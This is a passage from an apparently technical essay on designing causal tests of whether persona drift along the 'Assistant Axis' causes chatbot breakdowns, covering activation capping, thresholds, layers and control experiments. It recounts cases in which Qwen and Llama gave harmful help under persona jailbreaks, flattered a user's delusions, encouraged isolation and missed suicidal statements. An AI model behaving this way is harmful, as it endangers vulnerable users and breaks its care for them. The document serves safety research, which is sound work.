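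They scored each setting on 1,100 jailbreak prompts and on four benchmarks for instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In both models, the best trade-off between reducing harm and preserving ability came from setting the cap at the 25th percentile, at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They applied the cap at every token.

This procedure finds a good safeguard, which isn't quite what a causal test needs. Lu and colleagues kept settings that reduced harm and passed over others that may have removed the displacement equally well. If capping any of ten blocks of layers removes the displacement but capping only one stops the breakdown, the displacement is a doubtful explanation. Readers wouldn't see this if the experimenter reported only the successful block. An experimenter can avoid the problem by choosing the layers according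 to how well the cap restores the projection, before looking at the replies, or by reporting the results for every block.

### Which way the threshold points

Lu and colleagues' axis points toward the Assistant, so the suspect values are low and their cap sets a lower limit. Meek and colleagues' direction points toward the unwanted behavior, so their cap sets an upper limit. They call a lower limit a "floor". Confusing the two conventions invalidates the experiment without producing an error message. If the experimenter in the example imposed an upper limit of −1, the breakdown token would stay at $(3, -4)$ and the normal token would move from $(3, 1)$ to $(3, -1)$. The breakdown would continue, and the experimenter might conclude that the displacement did not contribute to it.

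The percentiles are also easy to misread, because they seem to count down from the most Assistant-like projection instead of up from the lowest. The 25th percentile would then be a value that only a quarter of the responses exceed. Lu and colleagues report that the default Assistant's mean lies at about the 25th percentile. If the percentiles counted up, three quarters of the responses would look more like the Assistant than its own average does, which would be odd in a collection made up largely of role-play. They also describe a cap at the 1st percentile as stricter than one at the 25th, but counting up, a lower limit at the 1st percentile would rarely take effect. This reading is an inference from the paper's wording, and anyone reusing the settings should confirm it against the released code and threshold files.

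The layer numbers need the same care. A funding proposal on Manifund, *assistant axis detection of persona drift in conditionally misaligned models*, calls the Qwen setting "p0.25" and gives the layers as 46 to 54. The extra layer, 54, probably comes from Python's range notation, in which 46:54 stops at 53.

The experimenter can check the direction of the cap by running the model on a few in-character responses and a few default Assistant responses, and printing the projection at a capped layer before and after the edit. The in-character projections should rise to the threshold, and any projections already above it should not change.

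### How often the cap acts on ordinary replies

Activation capping with a threshold near the Assistant's own mean would be active much of the time, although the name suggests a safeguard that stays idle until something goes wrong. This estimate is inferred from the position of the threshold, not measured.

If the projections of ordinary tokens are spread symmetrically around their mean and the threshold is at that mean, half of them fall below it, so the cap would edit about half the tokens of a normal reply at a given layer. If the projections also follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the cap raises the projections of the edited tokens by $0.8\sigma$ on average, which raises the average over all tokens by $0.4\sigma$. Lowering the threshold to $0.5\sigma$ below the mean would reduce the share of ordinary tokens edited to 31%, and lowering it to $\sigma$ below the mean would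 reduce it to 16%.

The threshold also seems to come from projections averaged over whole responses, while the cap acts on individual tokens. Individual tokens vary more than averages do, so even a reply whose average is well above the threshold would contain many tokens below it.

Capping at this setting therefore makes the model's projection somewhat more Assistant-like than usual. If the breakdown stops, the experimenter has shown that it does not occur at this slightly elevated projection, but it could still occur at the usual one. The frequent edits also make unintended changes to ordinary replies more likely.

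A lower threshold changes fewer normal tokens but removes less of the displacement. Suppose that the normal projections in the example have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of about −2.6 would leave about 95% of normal tokens unchanged, but it would raise the breakdown token only from −4 to −2.6, which is less than half of its displacement. Meek and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which a larger footprint comes with a stronger effect. Running the replay at two or three thresholds shows whether a result depends on the strictest one.

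A threshold can also be based on two separate sets of responses instead of a percentile of a mixed collection. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) recorded the range of values when a model described a concept in coherent English and again when it acted the concept out, then set the threshold midway between the tails of the two ranges. For a breakdown, the two ranges would come from normal and harmful replies by the same model, and the threshold would go in the gap between them, or in the middle of the overlap if they overlap.

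The same work capped the activation's cosine similarity with the direction instead of its projection onto the direction. The difference matters when activations vary in length. The activations $(3, -4)$ and $(6, -8)$ have projections of −4 and −8 but the same cosine, −0.8. A projection cap therefore edits the second more strongly, while a cosine cap treats both as equally far from the direction.

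However it was chosen, a threshold may not work in a different setting. When Meek and colleagues moved from programming tasks to questions in ordinary language, the distribution of projections changed. They used 91 of their 400 examples to choose new thresholds and tested on the other 309. The Manifund proposal raises a similar concern about fine-tuned models (models that have had further training), since Lu and colleagues' percentiles describe the original model. A replay on a substitute model needs its own direction and threshold, both chosen on conversations that the experimenter won't use in the final comparison.

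### Which layers to edit

Lu and colleagues found that they had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. This is likely because later layers can add the displacement back. Suppose a cap at one layer moves the breakdown token from $(3, -4)$ to $(3, -1)$, and the next layer attends to the user's message again and adds $(0.5, -2)$. The activation is now $(3.5, -3)$, so most of the removed displacement has returned. Capping that layer too would bring the second coordinate back to $-1$.

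Editing a single layer can be enough. Meek and colleagues made cheating much rarer in Qwen3.5-27B by editing only layer 35. However, they studied a different behavior and a different direction, so one layer may not be enough for a persona.

The depth of the edit affects what a negative result means. A cap at layers 46 to 53 of Qwen leaves the earlier layers untouched. If those layers have already encoded, along some other direction, that the reply will agree with the user, the cap comes too late to prevent the agreement. The breakdown would then persist even if an earlier displacement had helped to produce it. A very early cap can also fail, because the persona may not yet be clearly represented and the many later layers could restore the displacement. When a late cap fails, the experimenter should try earlier blocks before ruling out the persona direction.

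Each layer needs its own threshold as well as its own direction. Activations tend to grow as layers add to them, so a threshold that is ordinary at layer 53 could be extreme at layer 20.

### Which tokens to edit

An experimenter can edit the whole context, including the user's messages and the chatbot's earlier replies, or only the new tokens the model writes. Lu and colleagues edited every token. Meek and colleagues edited only the reasoning the model generated before acting.

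The choice matters because a transformer's attention mechanism lets each token draw on the activations of earlier tokens at every layer. If the experimenter edits only new tokens, the model can still draw on unedited activations from the user's message and its own earlier replies, so some of what the cap removes could return. If the breakdown stops anyway, the displacement during the writing of this reply was necessary for the breakdown. If it continues, the displacement in the context may be sustaining it.

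Editing the whole context closes that route but makes the result less specific, because the cap also changes how the model reads the conversation. A better reply could come from a different reading of the user's message. The cap may also be poorly calibrated for user messages, since Lu and colleagues built both the axis and the threshold from the model's own responses. User tokens may have different projections, and the cap could act on nearly all of them or hardly any. Measuring their projections in ordinary conversations would show how many the cap affects.

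An experimenter who wants to edit only the reply should still begin the intervention at the last token of the prompt, which is usually a marker that opens the chatbot's turn. The model uses the activation at that token to choose the first word of its reply, so an intervention that begins with the first new token cannot affect that word. If the user has asked whether the model is conscious and the first word is "Yes", much of the reply may follow from it.

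Running both versions is better than choosing one. If both give the same result, the difference between them does not matter for this breakdown. If only the whole-context edit works, the experimenter can restrict it to the user's messages in one run and to the earlier replies in another.

### When to begin

The turn at which to start removing the displacement depends on which turns' displacement is suspected of causing the breakdown. Suppose the harmful reply is the tenth. In a fixed-history replay, the experimenter can remove the displacement at all ten turns, the last five or only the tenth, while keeping the text before the reply the same. If removing it at the tenth turn alone prevents the harmful reply, the displacement at that turn was necessary, given everything already written. If removal works only when it starts at the first turn, something in the model's processing of the earlier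 turns matters. The earlier words alone cannot explain the difference, because they are identical in every run.

In a free-running replay, where an early edit also changes the later replies, capping from the first turn is the right test of whether a cap would have prevented the breakdown. Starting the cap just before the first harmful reply is a better test of whether it could have interrupted a breakdown already under way.

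The choice should depend on the projections in the baseline rerun, because the displacement does not always grow steadily. In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, the user's first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and the projection fell at once. It rose over later turns as the user asked for explanations and practical advice, until it was back in the Assistant's range. By then, Qwen refused a request for help with a fake passport in half of its runs. A cap that started this late would have had little displacement left to remove, so any remaining harmful replies would need another explanation.

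An experimenter could adjust the starting turn, like other settings, until the result looks good. Fixing it from the baseline projections before generating any capped replies prevents this.

### Checking that the displacement is gone

A replay with the cap switched on tests the hypothesis only if the cap really removed the displacement. The measurement that confirms this is the manipulation check. A simple version is the share of the displacement removed,

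$$\frac{p' - p}{\mu - p},$$

where $p$ is the projection before the edit, $p'$ the projection after it and $\mu$ the usual value. For the breakdown token in the example, capping removes all of the displacement, steering by 2 removes 67% and zero ablation removes 133%. A share well below 100% makes a persistent breakdown hard to interpret, and a share well above it does the same for a breakdown that stops.

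Danilov and colleagues used a similar check when they steered individual features of Gemma. They built a direction between the Assistant and role-play, and measured how far each intervention moved the residual stream along it compared with an unsteered run. Because they used the direction only for measurement and did not edit along it, the check was more informative than confirming a value the experimenter had just set.

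The layer at which the experimenter reads the projection is crucial, because a cap at layers 46 to 53 cannot directly change anything at layer 32. Within a single token, information passes only from lower layers to higher ones, and attention at a given layer draws on other tokens at that same layer. If the activation at layer 32 is $(3, -4)$ without the cap, it is the same with the cap for the same text.

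The cap can affect layer 32 only through the tokens the model generates. It changes the output of the last layer, and therefore which token the model picks. That token then passes through the network from the first layer when the model computes the next one. After a few sentences in the Assistant's voice, the projection at layer 32 will probably look like the Assistant's, whatever caused the model to write them.

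This affects how to read the graphs in Lu and colleagues' case studies. They capped late layers but plotted the projection at the middle layer, about layer 32 in Qwen and layer 40 in Llama. In the insider-trading conversation, the early drop in the projection disappeared when they applied the cap. Since the capped layers come after the middle one, the cap must have prevented the drop by changing the text the model wrote. The graph therefore confirms that the capped model wrote more like the Assistant, but it doesn't independently show that the cap removed the displacement. A system prompt that made the model behave well might have produced much the same graph.

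The experimenter can separate the cap's direct effect from the effect of new words by having the model read a fixed text without generating anything. The model reads the harmful reply from the baseline rerun once with the cap and once without. In Qwen, the projections before layer 46 should be identical in the two runs, apart from rounding. In the capped run, no projection at layers 46 to 53 should be below the threshold. The layers after 53 are the most informative because the cap does not directly constrain the projection there. If the displacement returns by layer 60, the cap removed it only briefly, and a breakdown that persists under the cap is weak evidence about whether the displacement was necessary.

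The check can also reveal software mistakes. Programs that run language models often store intermediate results for the context and reuse them on later turns. If the capped run reuses results stored during the baseline, the model will use an unedited context even though the experimenter meant to edit all of it. The two runs should also use the same program. Lu and colleagues found that benchmark scores were consistently 2% to 3% worse with vLLM than with Transformers, two common programs for running open-weight models, so running the baseline in one and the capped run in the other would produce a difference even if the cap did nothing.

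## What activation capping did in replayed conversations

Lu and colleagues replayed four conversations in which Qwen 3 32B or Llama 3.3 70B had behaved badly. When they capped activations along the Assistant Axis, the models gave much safer replies to the same user messages. No other published experiment seems to come closer to testing whether displacement along the axis causes a breakdown. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from only four conversations, with little information about how often they would have gone well without the cap.

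These were free-running replays, with the cap present from the first turn at the setting that had given the best results on jailbreaks.

### A role-play conversation in Qwen

One of the four conversations was the insider-trading role-play, in which Qwen received a jailbreak with instructions to be an information broker. Lu and colleagues say that a person or a frontier language model played the user in their case studies, so the user here could have been either.

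The projection started far from the Assistant and then varied with the type of question. It fell when the user asked about the broker's background, which required Qwen to invent a life story, and rose when the user asked how a hobby trader should do research. Without the cap, Qwen consistently gave unethical information until the projection recovered late in the conversation.

With the cap, Qwen still agreed to play the broker, but it refused the harmful requests or redirected the user to ethical alternatives. The cap therefore did not simply restore the default Assistant, and some information about the role must have survived in the rest of the activation or in the layers before the cap. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a single linear direction probably does not capture everything about the Assistant persona, and this case supports that view.

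At the end of the uncapped conversation, Qwen refused the fake-passport request in only half of the runs and presumably complied in the rest, even though its middle-layer projection had recovered by then. A low projection therefore does not seem to have been necessary for a harmful reply at this turn. If the runs shared the same conversation history, their activations were identical until Qwen wrote its first new token, so a difference in displacement before the reply could not explain why only some runs ended in refusal.

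The displacement may still have mattered earlier on. Qwen consistently gave harmful answers while the projection was low, and gave them less often once the projection recovered. But the questions had changed too, and a request for a fake passport may be easier to recognize as harmful than a request for financial information. Asking the passport question at several points in the conversation would at least partly separate the effect of the projection from the effect of the question.

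### Three conversations with vulnerable users

In the delusion case, a simulated user discussed AI consciousness with Qwen. Qwen first hedged, saying that it was not aware in the way the user was but did more than match patterns. The user rejected this answer and insisted that something else was happening, and the projection fell as the user kept pressing. When the user mentioned that family members were worried, Qwen replied that the user was not losing touch with reality, then praised the user as a pioneer who could see what a relative could not. The projection stayed low during these replies.

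The capped model discussed consciousness in a more measured way, did not endorse the user's theory, and encouraged healthier behavior. Lu and colleagues did not require it to deny that an AI could have experiences, since they consider a nuanced answer better than a flat denial. The harm they identified was the uncritical support for the user's beliefs.

This result suggests that a cap applied from the start can prevent such a conversation from escalating. It does not show that the displacement at a particular turn caused the reply at that turn. By the time the user mentioned the worried family, the original Qwen had a history of encouraging replies in its context, while the capped Qwen had a history of measured ones. The measured replies in its context might alone have produced the better answer. A fixed-history replay up to the message about the family would remove this difference.

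The social isolation case also involved Qwen, again with a person or a language model as the user. The user was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience, and Qwen presented itself as a companion who would always listen. As the projection slowly declined, the user proposed withdrawing from ordinary life, and Qwen approved. When the user said they would never speak to anyone else, Qwen promised to stay with them forever and did not suggest seeing other people. It also missed a possible reference to suicide. With the cap, Qwen still offered emotional support but directed the user toward people in the real world.

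Llama's conversation followed a similar course. A simulated user in emotional distress became attached to the model, which responded cautiously at first but later claimed that the relationship was special. Anthropic describes Llama as gradually taking on the role of a romantic companion. The projection fell slowly, and when the user said they wanted to leave the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea instead of recognizing an emergency. The capped model stayed engaged, suggested that the user also seek out other people, and identified the suicidal statements as signs of serious distress.

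The capped models stopped encouraging isolation but still offered support, so the cap did not work by making them refuse every emotional conversation. Lu and colleagues do not claim that these replies were the best possible response to someone at risk.

Reverse causation is harder to rule out in the isolation and suicide cases, because the projection fell slowly and the replies got worse over the same turns. In the role-play case, the projection dropped suddenly and was low from the first reply, before the model had built up a history of harmful answers.

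### Capping against 1,100 jailbreaks

The best quantitative evidence comes from a separate experiment with 1,100 jailbreaks covering 44 categories of harm. Each jailbreak combined a harmful question with an instruction to adopt a persona likely to answer it. Lu and colleagues found that capping reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60%, though Anthropic reports roughly 50% in its summary of the work.

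Both figures are proportions of the uncapped rate, which was between 65% and 89% in the three models. A 60% reduction would leave 26% to 35% of replies harmful. Without a persona instruction, only 0.5% to 4.5% of replies to the harmful questions were harmful. The cap therefore removed more than half of the harmful replies that the persona instructions had added, but it did not bring the models close to their normal behavior.

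The harm that remained after capping cannot depend on a projection below the threshold at the capped layers. The persona instruction was still in the context, and the model may have followed it using other directions, or later layers may have restored some of the displacement that capping removed.

An average reduction of 60% could mean that the cap stops 60% of the jailbreaks completely and has no effect on the rest, or that it makes every jailbreak somewhat less reliable. In the first case, displacement would be necessary for some harmful replies and irrelevant to others. Running each jailbreak many times with and without the cap would show which explanation is right, which matters to anyone who wants to apply the average to a single conversation.

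Choosing the best setting may have slightly exaggerated the reduction, but is unlikely to explain it. The team tried many combinations of layers and thresholds, and the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it really is. But with 1,100 prompts, a harm rate of about 30% has a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points if the prompts are independent, which is much smaller than the drop of around 39 to 53 points.

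The models were also tested on 541 instruction-following problems from IFEval, 1,400 general-knowledge questions from MMLU Pro, 1,000 mathematics problems from GSM8k and 171 emotional-intelligence questions from EQ-Bench. The chosen cap settings largely preserved performance, and some settings raised scores slightly. The cap therefore did not reduce harm by leaving the models unable to answer questions. These benchmarks consist mainly of short, self-contained tasks, though, so they are weaker evidence of how a capped model would handle a long conversation with a distressed user.

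Lu and colleagues also repeated the jailbreak experiment with a cap along a related direction, the leading component of the role vectors. This cap reduced harm less than the original cap in both models. The two directions are related but not interchangeable. Their cosine similarity is above 0.60 at every layer, which allows an angle of up to 53 degrees between them.

The weaker result suggests that the choice of direction matters, but the evidence is modest. Both directions separate Assistant-like roles from theatrical ones, so capping along either would probably have some of the same effects.

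### What steering away adds

Steering away from the Assistant can help show whether displacement alone is enough to cause harm. Lu and colleagues found a slight increase in harmful replies, but it is hard to interpret because most of the jailbreaks already worked and the output got worse at high steering strengths. Asking the same harmful questions without a persona instruction would be a better test, because the models gave harmful answers to these at most 4.5% of the time. If steering away raised this rate sharply while the text stayed coherent, displacement would be enough to cause harm without a malicious role. If the rate stayed near 4.5%, displacement would need something else to cause harm, such as a persona instruction or a user who invites the behavior.

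Capping can have a large effect even if steering away has a small one. If a harmful reply requires both a low projection and a harmful role in the context, capping would prevent the reply by keeping the projection from getting too low. Steering away would lower the projection but not add a harmful role, so an ordinary conversation would stay harmless. This would also explain why the demon role led to more harm than the angel role.

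### How much the four replays establish

The four capped replays need to be compared with uncapped reruns, since conversations chosen because they went badly often go better when rerun, as they did in DelusionEval. In their case studies, Lu and colleagues describe repeated uncapped runs only at the fake passport question.

Suppose the breakdown in each case would recur with probability $q$ in an uncapped replay, and that each capped result comes from a single run. A cap with no effect would still produce four good replays with probability

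$$(1-q)^4.$$

If $q$ is 0.8, this probability is 0.2%, so four good replays would be strong evidence for the cap. If $q$ is 0.5, it is 6%, and if $q$ is 0.3, it is 24%. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on $q$, which could be estimated by rerunning the baseline.

The length of the conversations makes it somewhat less likely that the capped replay looked better by chance. Qwen gave several harmful replies in the isolation case, and an uncapped rerun would have had to avoid all of them to look as good as the capped one. However, a better early reply, even if it came about by chance, could improve the rest of a free-running replay. The jailbreak results also make it unlikely that the cap does nothing, but the size of its effect in these conversations remains uncertain.

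Four successes also leave the failure rate under the cap very uncertain. If the breakdown had the same probability in each capped replay, four good results out of four would be compatible with a rate as high as 53% (one-sided 95% confidence limit). Twenty out of twenty would lower that limit to 14%. This weakness is easy to fix because generating dozens of replies takes little compute compared with building the axis.

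The case studies were also not a completely independent test of the cap. Lu and colleagues selected a setting for its performance on jailbreaks and benchmarks, then checked that it consistently reduced harm in the case studies. This check did not bias the result if the first setting passed, but the four successes would mean less if they had tried several settings and kept one that worked in every case. With $q = 0.5$, a useless setting would pass all four cases 6% of the time, but at least one of ten independent useless settings would pass all four 48% of the time. Testing the cap on new conversations, chosen after the setting was final, would avoid this problem.

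The graphs of the projection do not establish whether the cap improved the replies by removing displacement along the persona direction. They show a middle layer, but the cap acted at later layers and could affect the middle layer only through the text the model wrote. The uncapped curves also do not show how large the displacement was at those later layers. If the projection there had barely passed the threshold, the cap would have removed little displacement, and the better replies would need another explanation.

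The causal test doesn't depend on whether a person or another model wrote the user's messages. Qwen receives only text, so if the displacement caused its reply to a simulated user, it would also have caused its reply to a real user who sent the same words in the same context. But simulated users may write things that real users rarely write, and real conversations may break down in ways that simulations miss. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their conversations were probably not fully realistic and recommend repeating the work with human participants.

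They also acknowledge that behaviors such as encouraging dependence are hard to quantify, and propose having judge models compare steered and unsteered replies in pairs. That would be a useful addition to the case studies, which rely mainly on selected replies. A judge model that wasn't told which reply came from the capped model could score every turn against a written definition, so that the comparison covered unremarkable replies as well as striking ones.

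Readers can informally compare the default Llama 3.3 70B with a capped version, side by side, in a public demonstration from Anthropic and Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research. It includes prepared examples on isolation and sycophancy and also allows open conversation. Repeating a conversation there would give some sense of how much the replies vary, but a proper estimate requires a fixed protocol and many more runs.

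So far, the case studies support only the claims that capping late layers from the start of a conversation can prevent harmful replies in Qwen and Llama, and that displacement is a plausible reason for the original failures. Lu and colleagues go slightly further when they write that Llama's response to the suicidal user "appears to result from persona drift". They are right to hedge with "appears", because the experiment has not yet separated the displacement from the other things that changed with the cap.

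### Directions for individual traits

The Assistant Axis is a broad direction, but the harmful behavior in a breakdown may be quite specific. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues intervened on directions for individual character traits, including sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. They computed each direction as the difference in mean activations between responses to system prompts that encouraged the trait and responses to prompts that discouraged it.

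In the experiments, steering toward a trait made a model express it more, and steering against it could reduce the trait in models that had acquired it through fine-tuning. Strong steering during generation could also lower performance on a general-knowledge benchmark. Preventative steering, the proposed alternative, adds the unwanted direction during training so that the model has less need to learn the trait. It preserved the model's abilities better than steering during generation did.

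These results show that trait directions can influence the traits researchers built them for. They are less direct evidence about conversational breakdowns because the displacement came from steering, instructions or fine-tuning rather than a long exchange with a user. Preventative steering also changes the model's weights, so it cannot test whether a displacement during one recorded conversation caused a reply.

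Trait directions would still be a useful comparison in the delusion case. Lu and colleagues attribute Qwen's replies there to sycophancy, so an experimenter could replay the conversation with only the sycophancy direction capped, then with only the Assistant Axis capped. If the sycophancy cap stopped Qwen from endorsing the delusion, and the Assistant cap did so only when it also reduced the projection onto the sycophancy direction, sycophancy would be the better explanation. If the Assistant cap stopped the endorsement without changing that projection, leaving the Assistant persona would look more important.

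The two interventions may overlap considerably. Traits such as "grounded" and "transparent" lie toward the Assistant end of the axis, while "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" lie toward the other. If a cap adds $c$ along the Assistant Axis, it changes the projection onto another unit direction by $c$ times the cosine similarity between them. With a similarity of 0.3, raising the Assistant projection by 10 would raise the projection onto "grounded" by 3. The model might then stop endorsing a delusion because it is more grounded, even if its identity as an assistant had no effect.

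### Later tests on other conversations and models

No published study appears to have repeated the capping experiment on documented breakdowns. The closest later test is in *ContextEcho*, which gave Qwen 3 32B long coding transcripts and then steered it along the Assistant Axis. Steering restored the model's projection onto the axis but not its behavior, as scored by a judge model.

This result would be expected if the transcript lowered the projection and changed the model's manner by separate routes. The earlier text, once in the context, may also have been enough to sustain the changed manner. The result does not directly contradict the four case studies, because *ContextEcho* used steering instead of capping and measured departures from the usual assistant manner, not encouragement of delusions or self-harm. The transcripts also came from another model, and *ContextEcho* did not test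 the drift that develops from a model's own replies. There was no separate check on fluency, so some of the poor scores could reflect damage from the steering itself.

A different design lets the user respond to the steered replies, which avoids the mismatch between old user messages and new replies. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), an unsteered copy of the model played an emotionally distressed person and a steered copy answered, in 40 conversations of 10 turns each. However, the steered copy had a malicious system prompt, so the experiment tested whether steering could counteract a harmful instruction, not why a model without one would break down.

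*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. At each capped layer, the study projected Qwen's average default activation in each language onto the English axis and subtracted the English threshold, then averaged the differences across layers. A negative result means the English cap would alter the average default activation in that language even when the model was behaving normally. Someone replaying a breakdown in another language would therefore need to recalibrate the cap before drawing conclusions.

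There also appears to be no published replication on open-weight reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, or on mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Lu and colleagues name both as gaps in their work. They tested three dense models, which use the whole network for every token, and turned off Qwen's thinking mode.

In a reasoning model, the decision to agree with the user might form in the intermediate text, while the Assistant Axis comes from the activations of final replies. An experimenter would have to measure the projection onto the axis separately for the reasoning and the answer, then try capping each one. In a mixture-of-experts model, an edit to the residual stream can change which parts of the network process the token at later layers, so a small edit could have abrupt effects. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B would be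 a reasonable first model to test because it is an open-weight mixture-of-experts model that endorsed delusions fairly often in DelusionEval.

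## Controls that show whether the direction matters

If a breakdown recurs in the baseline rerun but not in the capped replay, editing the activations improved the replies, but not necessarily because it removed the displacement. Any disturbance might have interrupted a bad pattern, or the cap might make the model more careful in every conversation. Each control below changes one part of the experiment so that the displacement hypothesis and a rival explanation predict different results.

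| Control | Rival explanation | Result if displacement caused the breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions, with edits of the same size and frequency | Any disturbance this large stops the behavior | Harm stays near the baseline rate |
| Unrelated persona directions | Any change of character stops it | Harm stays near the baseline rate |
| The same cap on conversations that never drifted | The cap makes all replies safer | Harm changes little |
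| The reverse intervention on healthy conversations | An edit in either direction reduces harm | Harm stays the same or rises |
| A graded series of thresholds | One extreme setting produced the result | Harm falls as the cap removes more displacement, then levels off |

### Matching random directions to the cap

A cap edits only some tokens, and by varying amounts, so a constant push along a random direction is a poor control for it. For a better control, the experimenter records how often the cap acted at each layer and how much it added, then adds the same amounts equally often along a random direction.

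Recalculating the size of each edit during the control run would make the total edit too large. If the projection onto the persona direction is −4 and the threshold is −1, the real cap adds 3 at the first capped layer and only a small correction at the next. An edit along a random direction leaves that projection near −4, so the control would add about 3 at every capped layer.

Copying the record still matches only the nominal strength, meaning the length of the added vector. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, explain why this is not enough. Later layers respond much more to some directions than to others, so a persona direction could outperform a random one of equal length simply by disturbing the model more. They measure the disturbance with the KL divergence, which is a measure of how far the edit shifts the model's next-token probabilities, on neutral prompts that have nothing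 to do with the behavior. For a small edit of strength $c$ along a unit direction $v$,

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\, v^\top F v \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta s \approx c\, v^\top \nabla s .$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the probabilities are to edits in each direction, $s$ is the behavior score, and $\nabla s$ is its gradient. If $v^\top F v$ is 4 for the persona direction and 1 for a random one, the persona edit has four times the KL divergence at the same length, so the random edit has to be twice as long to produce the same divergence.

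Luo and colleagues adjusted every direction to nearly the same KL divergence before looking at behavior. In Qwen3-14B, a direction against sycophancy raised their score by 4.23, while 320 random directions raised it by 1.12 on average. A disturbance with no particular meaning could therefore produce about a quarter of the improvement, but none of the random directions matched the full effect.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found a sharper contrast at 109 settings across four models and seven behaviors. The real directions shifted the probability of the targeted answer by 0.124 on average, while random directions had almost no average effect, whether Raj matched them for length or for KL divergence. The averaging may explain the difference from *SteerCheck*, because Raj pooled settings that raised a behavior with settings that lowered it, and a disturbance that always pushed the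 answers the same way would largely cancel out. In a persona experiment, which measures only whether harm falls, such a disturbance would not cancel out, so the experimenter needs to measure the effect of random directions on the conversation being tested.

Small parts of a vector can also have large effects. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), the directions that behavior was most sensitive to made up 1% to 5% of a steering vector's squared length. Steering along them alone moved behavior the wrong way in 53% to 100% of cases, depending on the condition.

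Matching KL divergence on neutral prompts is less reliable when the intervention is a cap, because the cap may act less often on those prompts than during the breakdown. A safer design uses one set of random directions matched for length and frequency, and another matched for KL divergence on conversations similar to the breakdown but not used in the test.

A simpler control checks the editing software. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) describes four edits that should change nothing, such as adding zero or replacing an activation with itself. For a cap, the equivalent is a threshold so low that no token falls below it. If the replies change by more than ordinary sampling variation, the software is probably faulty.

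### Unrelated persona directions

If capping along the Assistant direction works better than capping along random directions, the choice of direction matters. But any meaningful change of character might have interrupted the breakdown, so another control caps along a persona direction unrelated to the Assistant.

Some components of the persona space that Lu and colleagues mapped could serve as controls. In Qwen, the second component runs from collective characters (the swarm, the hive) to individual ones (the teenager, the procrastinator), and the third runs roughly from empathetic characters to blunt ones. The second is the better control for a breakdown with a distressed user, because a change in empathy could plausibly improve the replies by itself.

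The control direction should be nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis. When Luo and colleagues grouped their directions by cosine similarity to the real one, those with a similarity of about 0.3 produced 73% of its effect, and those at about 0.5 produced 85%. These figures come from one behavior at one layer of one model, but they show how a control that partly resembles the tested direction could hide a real difference. The experimenter can remove the overlap by replacing the control direction $u$ with

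$$u' = \frac{u - \langle u, v\rangle v}{\lVert u - \langle u, v\rangle v\rVert},$$

which is perpendicular to $v$ and has length one.

Another control rebuilds the direction by the same procedure from the same responses, but with the labels shuffled. For the Assistant Axis, this would mean pairing each Assistant response with a role-playing response to the same question and swapping the two labels in a random half of the pairs. Shuffling should remove the contrast, but some of it often remains. Luo and colleagues found that 25.3% of their 320 shuffled directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original. Only four had a larger effect than the original, and all four had a similarity above 0.8. A shuffled direction that works as well as the original may be a close copy of it, so the experimenter should report the similarities along with the harm rates.

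### Conversations that never drifted

If the cap also reduces harm in conversations where the projection stayed at its usual value, the reduction there can't come from correcting a displacement. These control conversations must contain some harmful replies, or the cap would have no harm to reduce. The fake-passport request at the end of Lu and colleagues' insider-trading role-play may be a suitable case, if the projection had returned to its usual value at the capped layers as well as at the middle layer.

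Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cap lowers the harm rate from 60% to 30% in displaced conversations and from 55% to 45% in conversations that never drifted. If its general benefit is the same in both groups, about 10 of the 30 points in the displaced group are unrelated to the displacement. The two groups should have similar baseline rates, as they do here, to avoid a floor effect. A threshold lower than Lu and colleagues' would also make the comparison cleaner, because a cap at their threshold probably edits many tokens in ordinary replies.

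### Reversing the intervention

The reverse intervention takes a healthy conversation and lowers its projection to the value recorded in the breakdown. Lu and colleagues note that replacing "min" with "max" in their formula turns the lower limit into an upper one:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\max(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

With $v = (0, 1)$, an upper limit of −4 on the component along $v$ moves a normal token's activation from $(3, 1)$ to $(3, -4)$. The limit should be based on values seen during the breakdown, because a much lower limit would test a larger shift than the one that occurred.

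If the displacement turns the healthy conversation harmful, then a displacement of that size is enough to cause harm in that context. If the conversation stays healthy, the displacement may still have been necessary for the breakdown, in combination with the original user's message. The test is therefore most informative when the healthy conversation closely matches the original, like the one in which the user's sister, not the user, believes that the model has awakened.

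Steering the breakdown itself in both directions is also useful. If raising and lowering the projection both reduce harm, disturbance is a better explanation than the persona. In Raj's tests of free-form writing, a judge model scored sycophancy from 0 to 4. The average was 1.35 when Raj steered against sycophancy, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when Raj steered toward it. But the average score for hallucination, or making up facts, rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction. Someone who had steered only toward hallucination might have concluded that the direction controlled it.

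### A graded series of thresholds

Testing several thresholds can show how harm depends on the amount of displacement removed. If the breakdown projection is −4 and the usual value is −1, the experimenter could try thresholds of −3, −2, −1 and 0. Under the displacement hypothesis, harm should fall as the threshold rises to −1 and change little after that, since no displacement remains to remove. The fall could be abrupt, because the model might switch suddenly between two kinds of reply.

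If harm keeps falling once the threshold passes the projection's usual value, being unusually Assistant-like probably protects the model whether or not a displacement caused the breakdown. If harm falls only at a threshold of 0, returning the projection to normal was not enough, and the displacement is a poor explanation for the breakdown.

The random controls have to be repeated at every threshold. According to the formulas above, doubling the strength of a small edit doubles its intended effect but quadruples the KL divergence, so a control matched to the weakest setting would greatly underestimate the disturbance from the strongest.

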